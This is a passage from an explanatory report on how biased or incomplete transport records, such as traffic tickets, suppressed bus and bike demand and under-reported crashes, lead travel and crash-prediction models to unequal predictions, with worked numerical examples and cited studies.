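A newer version has the same weakness. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) combines the veil of darkness with an estimate of how much suspicion officers require before a stop, and applies the combined method to pedestrian stops in New York. The method requires each racial group's distribution of risk to be the same in light and darkness. In simulations it detected more of the biased precincts than an older method, but the simulated data satisfied that assumption.

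Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, study drivers whom police stopped more than once and whose race officers recorded differently across stops, which avoids comparing different people. Police were more likely to search or arrest the same driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic rather than white. This is evidence of bias after a stop, but it does not show whether the stop itself was fair.

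### What a model trained on tickets learns

Suppose a company trains a model to predict who will get a speeding ticket next year, and uses the prediction to measure how dangerous each driver is. It has records for 10,000 white and 10,000 minority drivers who speed equally often and by the same amount. If police ticket 500 of the white drivers, the Florida gap implies that they will ticket between 620 and 665 of the minority drivers. The model will then rate the minority drivers as 24 to 33 per cent riskier. Removing race from the inputs will not prevent this if postcode or another input predicts race well. The company will not find the error by testing the model on held-back tickets, because they contain the same bias.

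Adding measured speed as an input would not solve the problem either. Minority drivers would still get more tickets than other drivers at the same speed, so using the postcode could still improve the model's accuracy. The company would have to change what the model predicts. If minority drivers' crash rates are as similar to other drivers' as the Lyft data suggest, a model that predicted crashes would not gain accuracy by rating minority drivers as riskier, though gaps in crash records would still affect its predictions.

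A model trained on traffic tickets would also learn where officers patrol. Someone who speeds every day on a rural road without police gets no tickets, while someone who occasionally speeds past a regular checkpoint may get several. Predictions based on tickets will therefore understate the danger from drivers whom police rarely watch and overstate it for those they watch closely. The error will grow if police use these predictions to decide where to patrol.

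## Travel records as a record of past investment

A city could record every trip and crash without error and still train an unfair model, because people can only use the roads, buses and bikes that earlier decisions gave them. If planners cut a neighbourhood in two with a freeway decades ago, few people will walk across the freeway today. The count of walking trips is correct, and so is a forecast that few people will walk there next year. Checking the records against a second source will not reveal this societal bias.

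The National Academies report on equity data concludes that US policy and investment decisions have systematically disadvantaged some groups. Highway projects, for example, can bring more noise and air pollution to low-income and minority neighbourhoods while doing little to improve residents' access or reduce their travel costs.

### Redlining and freeway routes

In 1935 the US government had the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) draw maps that graded neighbourhoods from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous"). The grades influenced lending until 1974, according to *Estimating the Causal Effect of Redlining on Present-day Air Pollution* (2025). Residents of low-graded areas were less likely to get loans, and some grading criteria explicitly counted residents' race or ethnicity against an area, as *Using Machine Learning in Analyzing Air Quality Discrepancies of Environmental Impact* (2025) recounts.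 The practice became known as redlining.

Huang and Sehgal (2022), in *Association of historic redlining and present-day health in Baltimore*, compared 54 areas of the city. Life expectancy was 4.01 years lower (95 per cent interval 1.47 to 6.55) in areas that HOLC had mostly graded D than in those it had mostly graded A or B, after adjusting for present-day income and the share of African American residents. Adjusting for income could hide part of redlining's effect, since low income today may itself result from redlining. But D areas may already have been less healthy in the 1930s.

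The results also depend on which areas are compared. In Phoenix, *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025) found that D areas differed from top-graded areas on every variable, including poverty and tree cover, but hardly differed from B and C areas except in population density. The top-graded group contained only one area that HOLC had graded A. The other 149 were affluent, ungraded areas in nearby Gilbert, so comparing D areas with this group is largely a comparison of poor and rich areas.

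Freeways affect travel records directly, while redlining would affect them indirectly, for instance if families refused loans ended up far from jobs or unable to afford a car. In Los Angeles, planners bulldozed central neighbourhoods to connect new, mostly white suburbs to the rest of the region. They often chose routes through non-white areas for "slum clearance" or to protect business interests, according to *Local Inequities in the Relative Production of and Exposure to Vehicular Air Pollution in Los Angeles* (2023). The freeways displaced some residents and exposed those nearby to decades of pollution.

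Freeways and race are also linked in the San Francisco Bay Area today. Barajas (2018), in *Not all crashes are created equal*, compared 1,289 census tracts. Tracts with a freeway were on average 37.0 per cent white, 24.6 per cent Hispanic and 7.7 per cent Black, while those without one were 42.7 per cent white, 20.8 per cent Hispanic and 6.5 per cent Black. These figures do not show why engineers chose the routes, because some residents may have moved in later for cheaper housing.

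Barajas also found fewer bicycle crashes in tracts with more freeway, probably because cyclists are not allowed on freeways and cannot easily cross them. This link disappeared after adjustment for income and land use, but a model given only road data could learn that a freeway makes a neighbourhood safer for cycling.

### Unequal provision and suppressed demand

*Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (Zhao and Luo, 2026) reports 22.8 bike-share stations per 10,000 residents in the richest fifth of Manhattan neighbourhoods and 6.3 in the poorest fifth. In the Bay Area, tracts with a cycle path separate from the road had an average poverty rate of 9.5 per cent and were 5.0 per cent Black, compared with 11.7 and 8.0 per cent for tracts without one.

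As the scooter example in the first section showed, unequal service can make equal demand look unequal. Let D be the number of people who want to make a trip at a given place and time, S the number the service can carry, and T the number of trips in the record. Then

T = min(D, S)

and unmet demand is D − T. Suppose 500 people in each of two districts want to take a bus into town on a weekday morning. Hillside has 12 buses with 50 places each, and Riverside has four.

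| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| People who want a bus (D) | 500 | 500 |
| Places on buses (S) | 600 | 200 |
| Recorded trips (T) | 500 | 200 |
| Flawless forecast of trips | 500 | 200 |
| Unmet demand (D − T) | 0 | 300 |

The forecast has no error in either district, yet it understates the need in Riverside by 60 per cent.

The model may even appear to work better in Riverside to an auditor who compares its errors in the two districts. If demand in each district varies between 400 and 600 from day to day, Hillside's recorded trips will vary with it, and the model will make some mistakes. Riverside's buses are always full, so its recorded trips are always 200 and the model can predict them exactly. If a new housing estate raised Riverside's demand to 700, recorded trips would stay at 200, and the model would wrongly learn that the new residents had added no demand.

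Demand can be suppressed even when buses run half-empty, because the formula applies separately to each time and route. Suppose 60 people want to travel during the day and 40 at night, and the operator provides 150 places by day and none at night. Over 24 hours there are 150 places for 100 people, but the record contains only the 60 daytime trips and omits the 40 people who wanted to travel at night, including the hospital cleaner who works nights.

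Washington State's transport department, WSDOT (2023), lists people who work outside the usual hours, have low incomes or travel between jurisdictions among the people whom public transport serves poorly. It estimates that meeting residents' unmet needs would cost more than $890 million a year, or about $3,300 for each affected household, which implies roughly 270,000 households. This is the cost of providing the service, so it does not show how many trips are missing.

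Past service can also change D. Someone who has often found no bus or bike may stop looking for one, or buy a car. The method in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* uses trip records from existing stations, so it can infer how many people came and found no bike, but not how many had given up coming.

### The size of suppressed demand

Shared bikes and scooters provide the best evidence on suppressed demand, because operators' records show when a place had no vehicles. The simplest way to estimate demand is to divide the recorded trips by the share of time when at least one vehicle was available. If a street corner averages 3 trips between noon and 1 pm and has a scooter 30 per cent of that time, the estimated demand is 10 trips.

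This calculation leaves out people who walk to another corner to find a scooter. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (Paul, Flynn and Overney, 2023) allows for walks of up to a kilometre and applies its method to about 100,000 scooter trips in Providence, Rhode Island, from the summer of 2019. The city requires at least 5 per cent of each operator's trips to take place in each of five regions, and operators regularly missed this target in the South region. Officials wanted to know whether the cause was a lack of scooters or a lack of riders.

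Low trip counts seem to reflect both unmet demand and lower demand. In one part of the South region, estimated demand between noon and 3 pm was at least twice the number of recorded trips in more than half of the 400-metre squares. But even the estimated demand was much lower than in the city's busiest areas.

The method is least reliable where service is worst. Paul and colleagues simulated a city in which they knew the true demand. When scooters were never available outside the busy centres, both their method and the simpler one typically missed all the demand in isolated places. In the Providence data, they left out squares where someone had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a scooter, because the estimates there depended heavily on the starting values. The districts that operators have neglected most may therefore have no estimate.

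Suppressed demand also occurs in rich, well-served areas. *Estimating Real Demand* calculates a stock-out rate, 1 − T/D, which is the share of people who come for a vehicle and leave without one. In Manhattan in spring 2019, the rate was high on the Upper West and Upper East Sides in the morning, when residents were leaving for work, and in Midtown East and the financial district in the evening, when workers were leaving the office.

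The study gives no citywide rate, but its results suggest that shortages were large at some stations. At Manhattan stations where bikes might have run short, each additional person who wanted a bike in the evening peak was associated with only about 0.56 additional returned bikes. If returned bikes were the only supply, about 44 per cent of the extra demand would go unmet, though bikes already at the station or brought there by the operator would reduce this share. For scooters in Berlin in April 2021, the corresponding figure was 0.75, which implies 25 per cent unmet on the same assumption. Berlin's shortages also tended to be proportionally larger in areas with fewer recorded trips.

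Stock-out rates are not a good way to compare rich and poor districts, because a neighbourhood without a station cannot have a stock-out. A planner who relied on a map of these rates could therefore send more bikes to the Upper East Side and overlook a district that has none.

Researchers have no record of true demand to check these estimates against. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) treated the recorded demand at four New York stations as the truth, simulated shortages, and tested how well different methods recovered the original figures. When a station ran out, some simulated riders moved to another. A method that corrected for shortages but ignored this movement did worse on the training data than no correction. If ten people find one station empty and walk to the next, the second station's record overstates its own demand by ten. Unequal supply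 can therefore inflate the figures for a well-served area as well as lower them for its neighbour.

Adding service would be a more direct test, if researchers could separate new trips from those that had moved from older stations. New York's Citi Bike grew from 746 stations to 1,973 between 2018 and 2023. Zhao and Luo used stations from this expansion to test forecasts of recorded trips, but did not measure how much demand had gone unrecorded before the stations opened. They argue that low ridership in poorer areas may reflect cost and a lack of nearby stations. This is plausible, but their results do not show how much of the difference in ridership these factors explain.

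### Road design and unequal crash risk

Past neglect tends to lower trip counts but can raise crash counts. Barajas studied 7,088 bicycle crashes that police recorded in five Bay Area counties from 2011 to 2013.

| Group | Crashes per million residents | Crashes per million km cycled |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,590 | 3.5 |
| Black | 1,675 | 27.6 |
| Hispanic | 1,039 | 9.0 |
| Asian | 409 | 1.4 |

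Per kilometre, Black cyclists crashed nearly eight times as often as white cyclists. Almost all of this gap comes from the estimates of distance, since the rates per resident differ by only 5 per cent. The distances come from a national travel survey with little cycling data, and Barajas warns that errors in them could magnify or shrink the disparities. If the survey captured only half of Black residents' cycling, their true rate would be 13.8, still about four times the white rate. The gap could also be larger than it looks if police reports are missing. Barajas cites an earlier study in which injured Black pedestrians at one San Francisco hospital were about half as likely as white ones to have a police report.

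To test whether road design explained the differences, Barajas fitted the same statistical model to each group's crashes separately. The inputs included each tract's roads, bike lanes, land use, poverty and estimated cycling. Tracts with more principal arterials, which are wide main roads, had more crashes among white, Black and Hispanic cyclists. The coefficients imply that an extra kilometre of these roads per square kilometre is associated with about 5 per cent more crashes among white cyclists, 11 per cent among Black cyclists and 10 per cent among Hispanic cyclists. The paper's text describes far larger effects, which do not follow from its coefficients. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between groups could be due to chance. The evidence on quiet streets is stronger. Tracts with more local streets had fewer crashes among white cyclists, but not among Black or Hispanic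 cyclists.

Even after these adjustments, including those for road design, poorer tracts had more crashes among Black and white cyclists. Each group also had more crashes in tracts where it made up more of the population. Barajas takes this as a sign that roads are worse in neighbourhoods of colour, although the pattern was strongest for white cyclists. A simpler explanation is that more Black cyclists ride where more Black people live, and the model does not estimate cycling separately for each group.

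Kitali, Kalambay and colleagues (2025) examined both roads and crashes in *Social and Infrastructure Factors Shaping Road Safety*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They compared deaths by race in Ohio, Texas and Washington State, and modelled severe injuries by census tract. In Ohio, the death rate for Black pedestrians rose from 1.4 per 100,000 residents in 2013 to more than 3 in 2022. In Washington, the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native pedestrians reached 20 per 100,000 in 2021, 12 times the state average. These rates do not account for how much each group walks.

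The researchers also scored road segments in three cities on how well their design should prevent deaths and serious injuries. Such scores can reveal a dangerous road even if police record few of its crashes. Roads scored worse in disadvantaged parts of Cleveland and Seattle. The gap was smaller in Austin, and the researchers attribute this to the city's safety programme. In Washington, tracts with more unmarked crossings had 2.9 times the rate of severe and fatal pedestrian injuries, although such crossings may also be more common where more people walk.

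A companion study for the same foundation, *Examining Traffic Safety across Communities* (Ryan, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2025), found a less consistent link with race. It compared counties across the country and census tracts in Arizona, Maryland, North Carolina and Oregon, measuring each area against the best performers. Areas with higher poverty consistently had higher crash risk. But tracts with more Black residents had higher risk in Maryland and lower risk in Oregon, while those with more white residents had lower risk in Maryland and higher risk in Arizona and Oregon. An area's racial make-up is therefore an unreliable proxy for the quality of its roads.

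Unequal crash rates alone do not prove that roads are unequal. In the same study, men died in crashes at about 3.5 times the rate of women, although men and women live on the same streets. Crashes also do not always happen near the victim's home. In Cali, Colombia, *Unequal risk* found that pedestrian injuries were concentrated in poorer residential areas, while deaths clustered in a few high-risk districts. A city that looked only at where victims lived could miss the roads where they were killed.

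### Whether accurate data can be biased

A bus operator could object that a forecast is not biased if it matches the trips people make. The operator has to schedule drivers for those trips, and a forecast adjusted to look fairer would leave some buses empty and others overcrowded.

This dispute is partly about words, since someone could reserve "bias" for statistical error and call everything else injustice without changing any prediction. The rest depends on what the forecast is for, as with the driver roster in the first section. If the timetable is fixed, S does not change and T is the right thing to predict, so the objection holds.

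The objection fails when the planner is deciding how much service to provide, because that means choosing S. Four more buses would raise trips in Riverside from 200 to 400 but add none in Hillside. A planner who ranked the districts by forecast trips would send the buses to Hillside. Because the decision depends on D and the model predicts T, this would be a mistake even for an operator who cared only about fares.

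The problem is harder when the estimate of D is also correct. Years without a bus may have led Riverside's residents to buy cars they can barely afford, so few would now take a bus. Better statistics would not settle whether the district should get a bus service. The National Academies committee notes that the fairest project may not be the most economically efficient, and that choosing between them requires measures of equity. One such measure is the number of jobs residents can reach by public transport in 30 to 60 minutes, which planners can calculate without counting anyone's trips.

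Zhao and Luo show how to make this choice without altering the forecast. They ranked possible sites for new bike stations by predicted demand, then added a fixed bonus to sites in tracts with below-median income. In New York, these tracts contained 52 per cent of the possible sites. Their share of the top ten sites was 20 per cent without the bonus and 60 per cent with it. The operator could still use the original predictions to plan daily work.

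Another part of Zhao and Luo's method does alter the forecast, by penalising the model during training for predicting different demand per resident in richer and poorer tracts. The penalty could make the forecast less useful for daily operations if demand really differs between those tracts. It could also bring the forecast closer to hidden demand, but Zhao and Luo measured accuracy against recorded trips, so we can't tell from their test whether it does.

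Few US agencies formally weigh equity when they choose projects. In a 2022 survey described in the National Academies report, only three of the 35 state transport departments that responded included a numerical equity check in their main investment programme. Nearly half of the 40 largest regional planning bodies assessed equity, and they did so by measuring how close projects were to disadvantaged communities. By that measure, a freeway through a poor neighbourhood would count as an investment in it, but the committee points out that being near a project does not guarantee better access.

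An accurate crash forecast can help a neglected area. If a city spends its safety budget where it expects the most crashes, a neighbourhood with dangerous roads will get higher priority, as long as police record its crashes and people still use its streets. But an insurer could use the same forecast to charge the residents more.

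## How a model turns biased data into unequal predictions

To train a model, a developer chooses a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the recorded value, and adjusts the model until the average loss over all the records is as low as possible. Every record counts equally in that average, so a group influences the result in proportion to its share of the records. For two groups A and B,

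average loss = (A's share × A's average loss) + (B's share × B's average loss)

### How a small group loses out

Take a dataset in which 90 per cent of the records come from a group that averages 10 trips a week and 10 per cent from a group that averages 4. A model with no inputs has to make the same prediction for everybody. If the loss is the square of the error, the best prediction is the overall mean:

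0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

Predicting 9.4 trips for everyone misses the large group's average of 10 by 0.6 and the small group's average of 4 by 5.4. Predicting 7 would miss both by 3, but these misses would add 9 to the average squared error instead of 3.24, so training favours 9.4. If the loss is the absolute error and everyone in a group makes the same number of trips, the best prediction is 10 and the small group has no influence on it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss for a small group.

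If the small group is really 30 per cent of the population, sampling bias accounts for only 1.2 trips of the 5.4-trip miss. Representative data would give a prediction of 8.2, which would still miss that group by 4.2 trips.

A group's influence on a model depends on its share of the records, which may differ from its share of the people. If a developer trains a model on raw phone locations, the fifth of New York users who produce about 60 per cent of the data have about 60 per cent of the influence.

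Better inputs can remove the gap. If everyone in the large group owns a car and nobody in the small group does, a model that takes car ownership as an input can predict 10 trips for the large group and 4 for the small one. The small group's share of the data then matters only because fewer records give a noisier estimate. With 900 and 100 records, and a standard deviation of 3 trips within each group, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.1 and 0.3 trips.

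Adding inputs helps only if they distinguish the groups. Night workers and day workers may have the same age, income and number of cars, and a model that uses only those traits will predict the same trips for both. The model may also be too simple to represent how the groups differ. Suppose rain cuts trips by 1 in a group that makes up 90% of the data and by 3 in the other 10%. If both groups get the same weather, a model with a single rain effect will estimate a cut of 1.2 trips for everyone.

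Even a flexible model may not learn a small group's distinct pattern, because developers often penalise complexity to stop a model from fitting noise. In the example, predicting the groups separately lowers the average squared error by 3.24. If the small group made up 1 per cent of the records instead of 10, the improvement would be only 0.36, and the complexity penalty could easily outweigh it.

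Collecting more data from a group therefore helps only in some cases. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a group's share of the training data can be crucial to the model's performance on that group or make no difference, and that how the model represents the groups internally helps predict which. The study warns against using this result as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

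### Why crash counts cannot reveal the reporting rate

More records or better inputs do not solve the problem if the recorded values are wrong. Let λ be the average number of crashes a year on a street and r the reporting rate. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and police record each one with probability r, then

recorded crashes ~ Poisson(r × λ)

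A street that averages 60 recorded crashes a year could have 60 crashes that police always record, 100 that they record 60 per cent of the time, or 300 that they record 20 per cent of the time. Another ten years of records would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not help distinguish between these cases. The variation from year to year would not help either, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, which is 60 in all three cases. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that full reporting (r = 1) always fits the data unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

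Analysts often try to separate r from λ by linking each to traits of the street or district. Traffic volume might predict crashes, for example, and distance from a police station might predict reporting. But the data do not show whether a trait affects the number of events or the chance of recording them, and Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) warn in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* that their model cannot resolve this by itself. Population density, which predicted whether San Francisco's emergency calls had a matching crash record, could plausibly affect both.

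If the same traits enter both parts of the standard model, a solution with reporting rate r and true rate λ fits the data as well as one with reporting rate 1 − r and true rate λ × r / (1 − r). The two solutions can give opposite answers about which of two streets is more dangerous.

| | Recorded crashes | First solution | Its twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street 1 | 40 | 50 crashes, 80% recorded | 200 crashes, 20% recorded |
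| Street 2 | 40 | 80 crashes, 50% recorded | 80 crashes, 50% recorded |

Brennan and colleagues describe work by Papadopoulos and Silva on how an analyst can rule out a second set of estimates that fits the data equally well. The analyst can do this by knowing in advance whether some trait raises or lowers reporting, or by finding a trait that affects reporting but not crashes.

Even then the estimates can be very imprecise. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 places in which one trait affected only the true rate and another affected only reporting. Over 5,000 repetitions, the 95 per cent range of estimates for the reporting effect always included zero, however strong the true effect was. An analyst with data on 50 districts might be unable to tell whether reporting rises or falls with the trait.

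Researchers can use outside information to estimate the reporting rate. Stoner and colleagues estimated tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil using a prior estimate of the average reporting rate, since no region had a complete count. Separate studies had estimated the country's detection rate at 84 to 91 per cent. Linked hospital records could provide similar information about the reporting rate for crashes.

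Repeated reports of one event can also be used to estimate the reporting rate. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied complaints about street trees in New York. The first complaint shows that a problem exists. Dividing the number of further complaints by the time until an inspector arrives gives an estimate of how quickly people report such problems. For instance, six further complaints about several fallen trees over a combined 30 days would give a rate of one every five days. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. The method would not work on police crash files, which normally hold one report per crash, but it might work on 911 calls if dispatchers log every caller.

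The effect of under-reporting on a crash model depends on what causes the under-reporting. *A method to account for and estimate underreporting in crash frequency research* examined 21,340 segments of two-lane rural highway in Pennsylvania over eight years. Ignoring under-reporting biased the estimated effect of a road feature by up to 16.8 per cent if the feature influenced both crashes and reporting. For features that influenced only crashes, the model that allowed for under-reporting gave estimates that agreed with those of ordinary models. However, the 16.8 per cent is a difference between two models, and the one that allows for under-reporting depends on its own assumptions.

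### When under-reporting reverses a ranking

Unequal reporting, like the pedestrian camera in the first section, can put the wrong street at the top of a city's list. If police record 90 per cent of a year's crashes on street A but only 60 per cent of those on street B, A can rank above B even when B had more crashes.

| | True crashes | Reporting rate | Recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street A | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
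| Street B | 120 | 0.6 | 72 |

Street B has 20 per cent more crashes than street A but appears to have 20 per cent fewer. The order reverses whenever A's reporting rate divided by B's (here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5) is larger than B's true count divided by A's (120 / 100 = 1.2). Small differences in reporting can therefore reverse the order of streets with similar true counts, while a street with twice as many crashes as another still ranks higher unless its reporting rate is less than half the other's.

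With more data, the model becomes more likely to learn the wrong order. In a single year, B would come out ahead of A by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Over ten years, the expected totals are 900 for A and 720 for B, and B would almost never come out ahead.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports the same kind of reversal in crime prediction. Because victims reported crimes at different rates across areas, the predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime areas with little reporting to areas with more reporting.

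### Under-reporting in crash-severity models

Crash-severity models estimate how likely a crash is to cause a given level of injury. Minor crashes are the most likely to be missing from the data, so recorded crashes are more severe on average than crashes overall. Yamamoto, Hashiji and Shankar (2008), in *Underreporting in traffic accident data, bias in parameters*, compared models that allowed for under-reporting with models that did not. The models that ignored it gave larger estimates of how much fixed objects, such as trees and poles, and environmental conditions affect injuries. They also gave larger estimates for the effect of wearing only a lap belt or only a shoulder belt, but not for wearing both. The study used real crashes, so the true effects were unknown.

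Simulation avoids that problem because the researcher sets the true effects. In the dissertation *Investigating the Effects of Sample Size, Model Misspecification and Underreporting*, Ye (2011) generated 50,000 crashes at five severity levels, deleted between 5 and 80 per cent of those at one level, and fitted a model to the rest. Ye repeated the process 100 times.

In the multinomial logit, the simplest model, the estimated effect of the input variable stayed at its true value of 1.00 even when 80 per cent of the records for one injury level were missing. Only the constants, which set how common each level is, were wrong. The constant for the depleted level fell from 0 to −1.61, the logarithm of the share of records left (0.2). Such a model would correctly estimate how much the variable changes the odds of each injury level, but would get the overall share of each level wrong. The estimated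 effect fell to as low as 0.89 in the ordered probit, another common model, and to as low as 0.40 in the mixed logit, which lets an effect vary from crash to crash.

Giving more weight to records from the underreported level restored the estimates when Ye used the true reporting rates. Weighting helped much less when 40 per cent of one level's records were missing but Ye assumed 20 or 60 per cent. In the multinomial logit, for example, the total error was 0.68 without weights, 0.22 with weights based on the true rates, and 0.46 or 0.59 with weights based on the wrong ones.

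The multinomial result applies only if reporting depends on severity alone, as it did in these simulations. For example, drivers and cyclists might each have 100 severe crashes and 900 minor ones. If police record all the severe crashes, but only 60 per cent of drivers' minor ones and 30 per cent of cyclists', the records will show 540 minor crashes for drivers and 270 for cyclists. Cyclists' odds of severe injury will then appear twice as high as drivers', although the true odds are equal. The error is now in the estimated effect of cycling, and using one weight for each severity level would not remove it.

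The pattern of missing records can matter more than their number. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Snow, Porter and Williams that deleted reported deer and moose collisions at random. The study's conclusions held until about 70 per cent of the records were missing, partly because the collisions clustered in the same places. Random deletion lowers every road's count by roughly the same proportion, so it cannot test what happens when one district loses a much larger share of its records than another.

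Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, tries to recover the missing crashes. The method assumes that the change in a car's speed during a crash follows an exponential distribution, in which smaller changes are always more common, and that the chance of reporting rises with that change along an S-shaped curve. It then estimates how many crashes are missing by comparing the number of low-speed crashes in the records with the number expected from the exponential curve. Morando estimates that about 77 per cent of damage-only rear-end crashes go unreported, but this figure depends on the assumed curve at low speeds, where few records exist to check it. The method also produces one reporting curve rather than a separate one for each neighbourhood.

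### Why testing on held-out records hides the error

A model that predicts 90 recorded crashes on street A and 72 on street B will score almost perfectly on held-back police records. A model that correctly predicts the actual totals, 100 and 120, will appear to be wrong by 10 and 48, so a developer who picks the better score will reject the accurate model. Splitting the data by street or by year instead of at random makes no difference if the reporting rates are the same on both sides of the split.

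In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) used city inspections as a second source to test against. They combined about 1 million inspection scores with 9.6 million complaints to New York's 311 service about problems such as damaged streets and rats. They removed inspections that complaints had probably prompted, trained models on 18 months of data and tested them on the following six months. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the later records, where 1 is perfect.

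| Training data | Later complaints | Later inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Complaints and inspections | 0.24 | 0.53 |

An analyst with only complaints to test on would choose the first model, even though its predictions are almost useless for learning what conditions inspectors found. The two columns do not cover quite the same problems, because the city's inspections covered only five of the 139 complaint types. The complaints-only model also could not learn how conditions relate to complaints, so its low score comes partly from guesswork about that link.

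Held-out tests can reveal a reporting problem if the reporting rate changes between the training and test periods. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions* cites North Dakota, where a new rule sharply reduced reported collisions. A model trained on the earlier years would overpredict reported collisions in the later ones, though someone unaware of the rule might conclude that the roads had become safer.

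### When equal errors preserve the harm

Fairness criteria also usually compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Equalized odds, which *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) calls error-rate balance, makes this comparison for both false negatives and false positives.

Two hypothetical districts each have 1,000 streets, 100 of them dangerous. Crash records identify 90 of the dangerous streets in the first district and 60 in the second. A perfect model flags all 100 in each. Judged against the records, it has no false negatives, but it appears to raise 10 false alarms among the first district's other 910 streets (1.1 per cent) and 40 among the second district's other 940 (4.3 per cent). To an auditor, the model seems to flag too many streets in the second district. Lowering the false-alarm rate there to 1.1 per cent would mean removing about 30 flags. If these came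 from the supposed false alarms, the model would pass the audit but find only about 70 per cent of the dangerous streets in the district with worse records.

The false-negative rates are correct here, and they can remain correct when reporting rates differ, provided that the recorded dangerous streets in each district are a random sample of all its dangerous streets. This condition is unlikely to hold for a model trained on the records, because the model may learn to find the kinds of dangerous street that police tend to record. Equality of opportunity constrains only false negatives, so it is less vulnerable to biased records than equalized odds, but it is not immune, as the bus example in the first section showed.

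Mitchell and colleagues note that mathematical definitions of fairness usually do not account for sampling and measurement error. Equalising errors across groups can still be useful when an auditor has reason to think the records are equally accurate for each group, or can compare predictions with a better source.

### Why deleting race or income is not enough

Even if a developer removes race and income from the inputs, a model can recover much of the same information from location. People of similar race and income often live near each other, as *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* (Flynn, Guha and colleagues, 2022) points out.

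Suppose the two groups from earlier, which average 10 and 4 trips a week, live in two districts of equal size. The first group makes up 90 per cent of one district and 10 per cent of the other. A model given only the district predicts 9.4 trips in the first and 4.6 in the second. The average prediction is therefore 8.9 for members of the first group and 5.1 for members of the second. This preserves 64 per cent of the original six-trip gap, although the model never receives anyone's group. More precise location data usually preserves more of the gap, since city blocks tend to be more uniform than districts.

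If the second group's low figure comes from missing records or poor bus service (the suppressed demand described in the previous section), the model carries that distortion into its predictions for the group's district. It predicts 4.6 trips instead of 10 even for people from the first group who live there.

Location can also reflect differences in how problems are reported. Flynn and colleagues describe an app, launched in Boston in 2012, that detected potholes from the jolts of phones in passing cars. Smartphone owners were then mostly well off, so the app under-reported potholes in poorer neighbourhoods. Even without income as an input, a model trained on the app's data could learn to predict smoother roads in those neighbourhoods.

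Deleting location as well would remove useful information, since a street's width, traffic and bus service depend on where it is. Deleting a group input can also widen the gap in error between groups. In the opening example, a model given each person's group could predict 10 for one group and 4 for the other, while a model without that input predicted 9.4 for everyone.

Information about groups also helps detect under-reporting. Balachandar and colleagues used census data to estimate how reporting varied among neighbourhoods where inspectors had found similar conditions. Residents complained more in richer, denser and whiter neighbourhoods, and in those with more graduates and older residents. Without the census data, the researchers could not have measured these differences or adjusted for them. Whether an analyst should use race to check the data is a separate question from whether a model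 should use it to make a decision.

### How spatial smoothing spreads errors

Many areas have too few records for a stable estimate, so models often borrow information from the areas around them. A simple version of this spatial smoothing is

estimate = w × the area's own rate + (1 − w) × its neighbours' average rate

where w is close to 1 for an area with plenty of data and close to 0 for one with little. Graph neural networks, the type of model that Balachandar and colleagues used, do something similar by repeatedly combining each area's information with its neighbours'.

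Averaging over neighbours reduces random errors, which partly cancel out, but not an error the neighbours share. Suppose a small district and all its neighbours have 12 crashes per million vehicles. Police record every crash in the district but only half of those around it, so the neighbours' recorded rate is 6. With w = 0.2, the estimate for the district is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, which is 40 per cent too low even though the district's own records are complete. An area with almost no records would get an estimate close to 6, which might look reliable because it matches the recorded rates around it.

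Coverage gaps often cluster, as they did in the Mexican phone data. Clustering also makes bias harder to test for. Flynn and colleagues cite work showing that common bias tests give too many false positives when they treat neighbouring areas as independent.

Smoothing can also help uncover under-reporting. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) uses the fact that urban problems such as storm damage often affect adjacent areas. If several neighbourhoods report damage and the one between them reports none, the model infers that reports are probably missing. Using reports from just after a storm, the model predicted reports from the following days better than simpler methods. Because this test compares predictions with later reports, it cannot show how well the model works in places where nobody ever reports.

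The approach works best when the events vary smoothly from place to place and reporting does not. If reporting also varies smoothly, a model that smooths only the true rate can wrongly estimate low danger in a region where reporting is poor. In San Francisco, the share of emergency calls with a matching crash record varied between police districts. A sudden drop in recorded crashes between similar streets on either side of a district boundary could therefore indicate under-reporting. In the middle of a district, however, all the neighbouring streets may have the same shortfall, so no such drop would appear.

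## Measured gaps in models that predict travel

To audit a travel model, researchers split its test records by race, income or place and compare the model's errors across groups. Like any test on held-out records, such an audit can't detect trips missing from the records.

### Travel choices in household surveys

Zheng and colleagues, who applied equality of opportunity to transport in 2021, compared logistic regression with neural networks. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, such as income and age, and converts the total into a probability. A neural network passes the inputs through several layers, so it can learn more complicated patterns. The researchers trained both on the 2017 US National Household Travel Survey to predict who often cycles, drives, takes the bus or uses ride-hailing.

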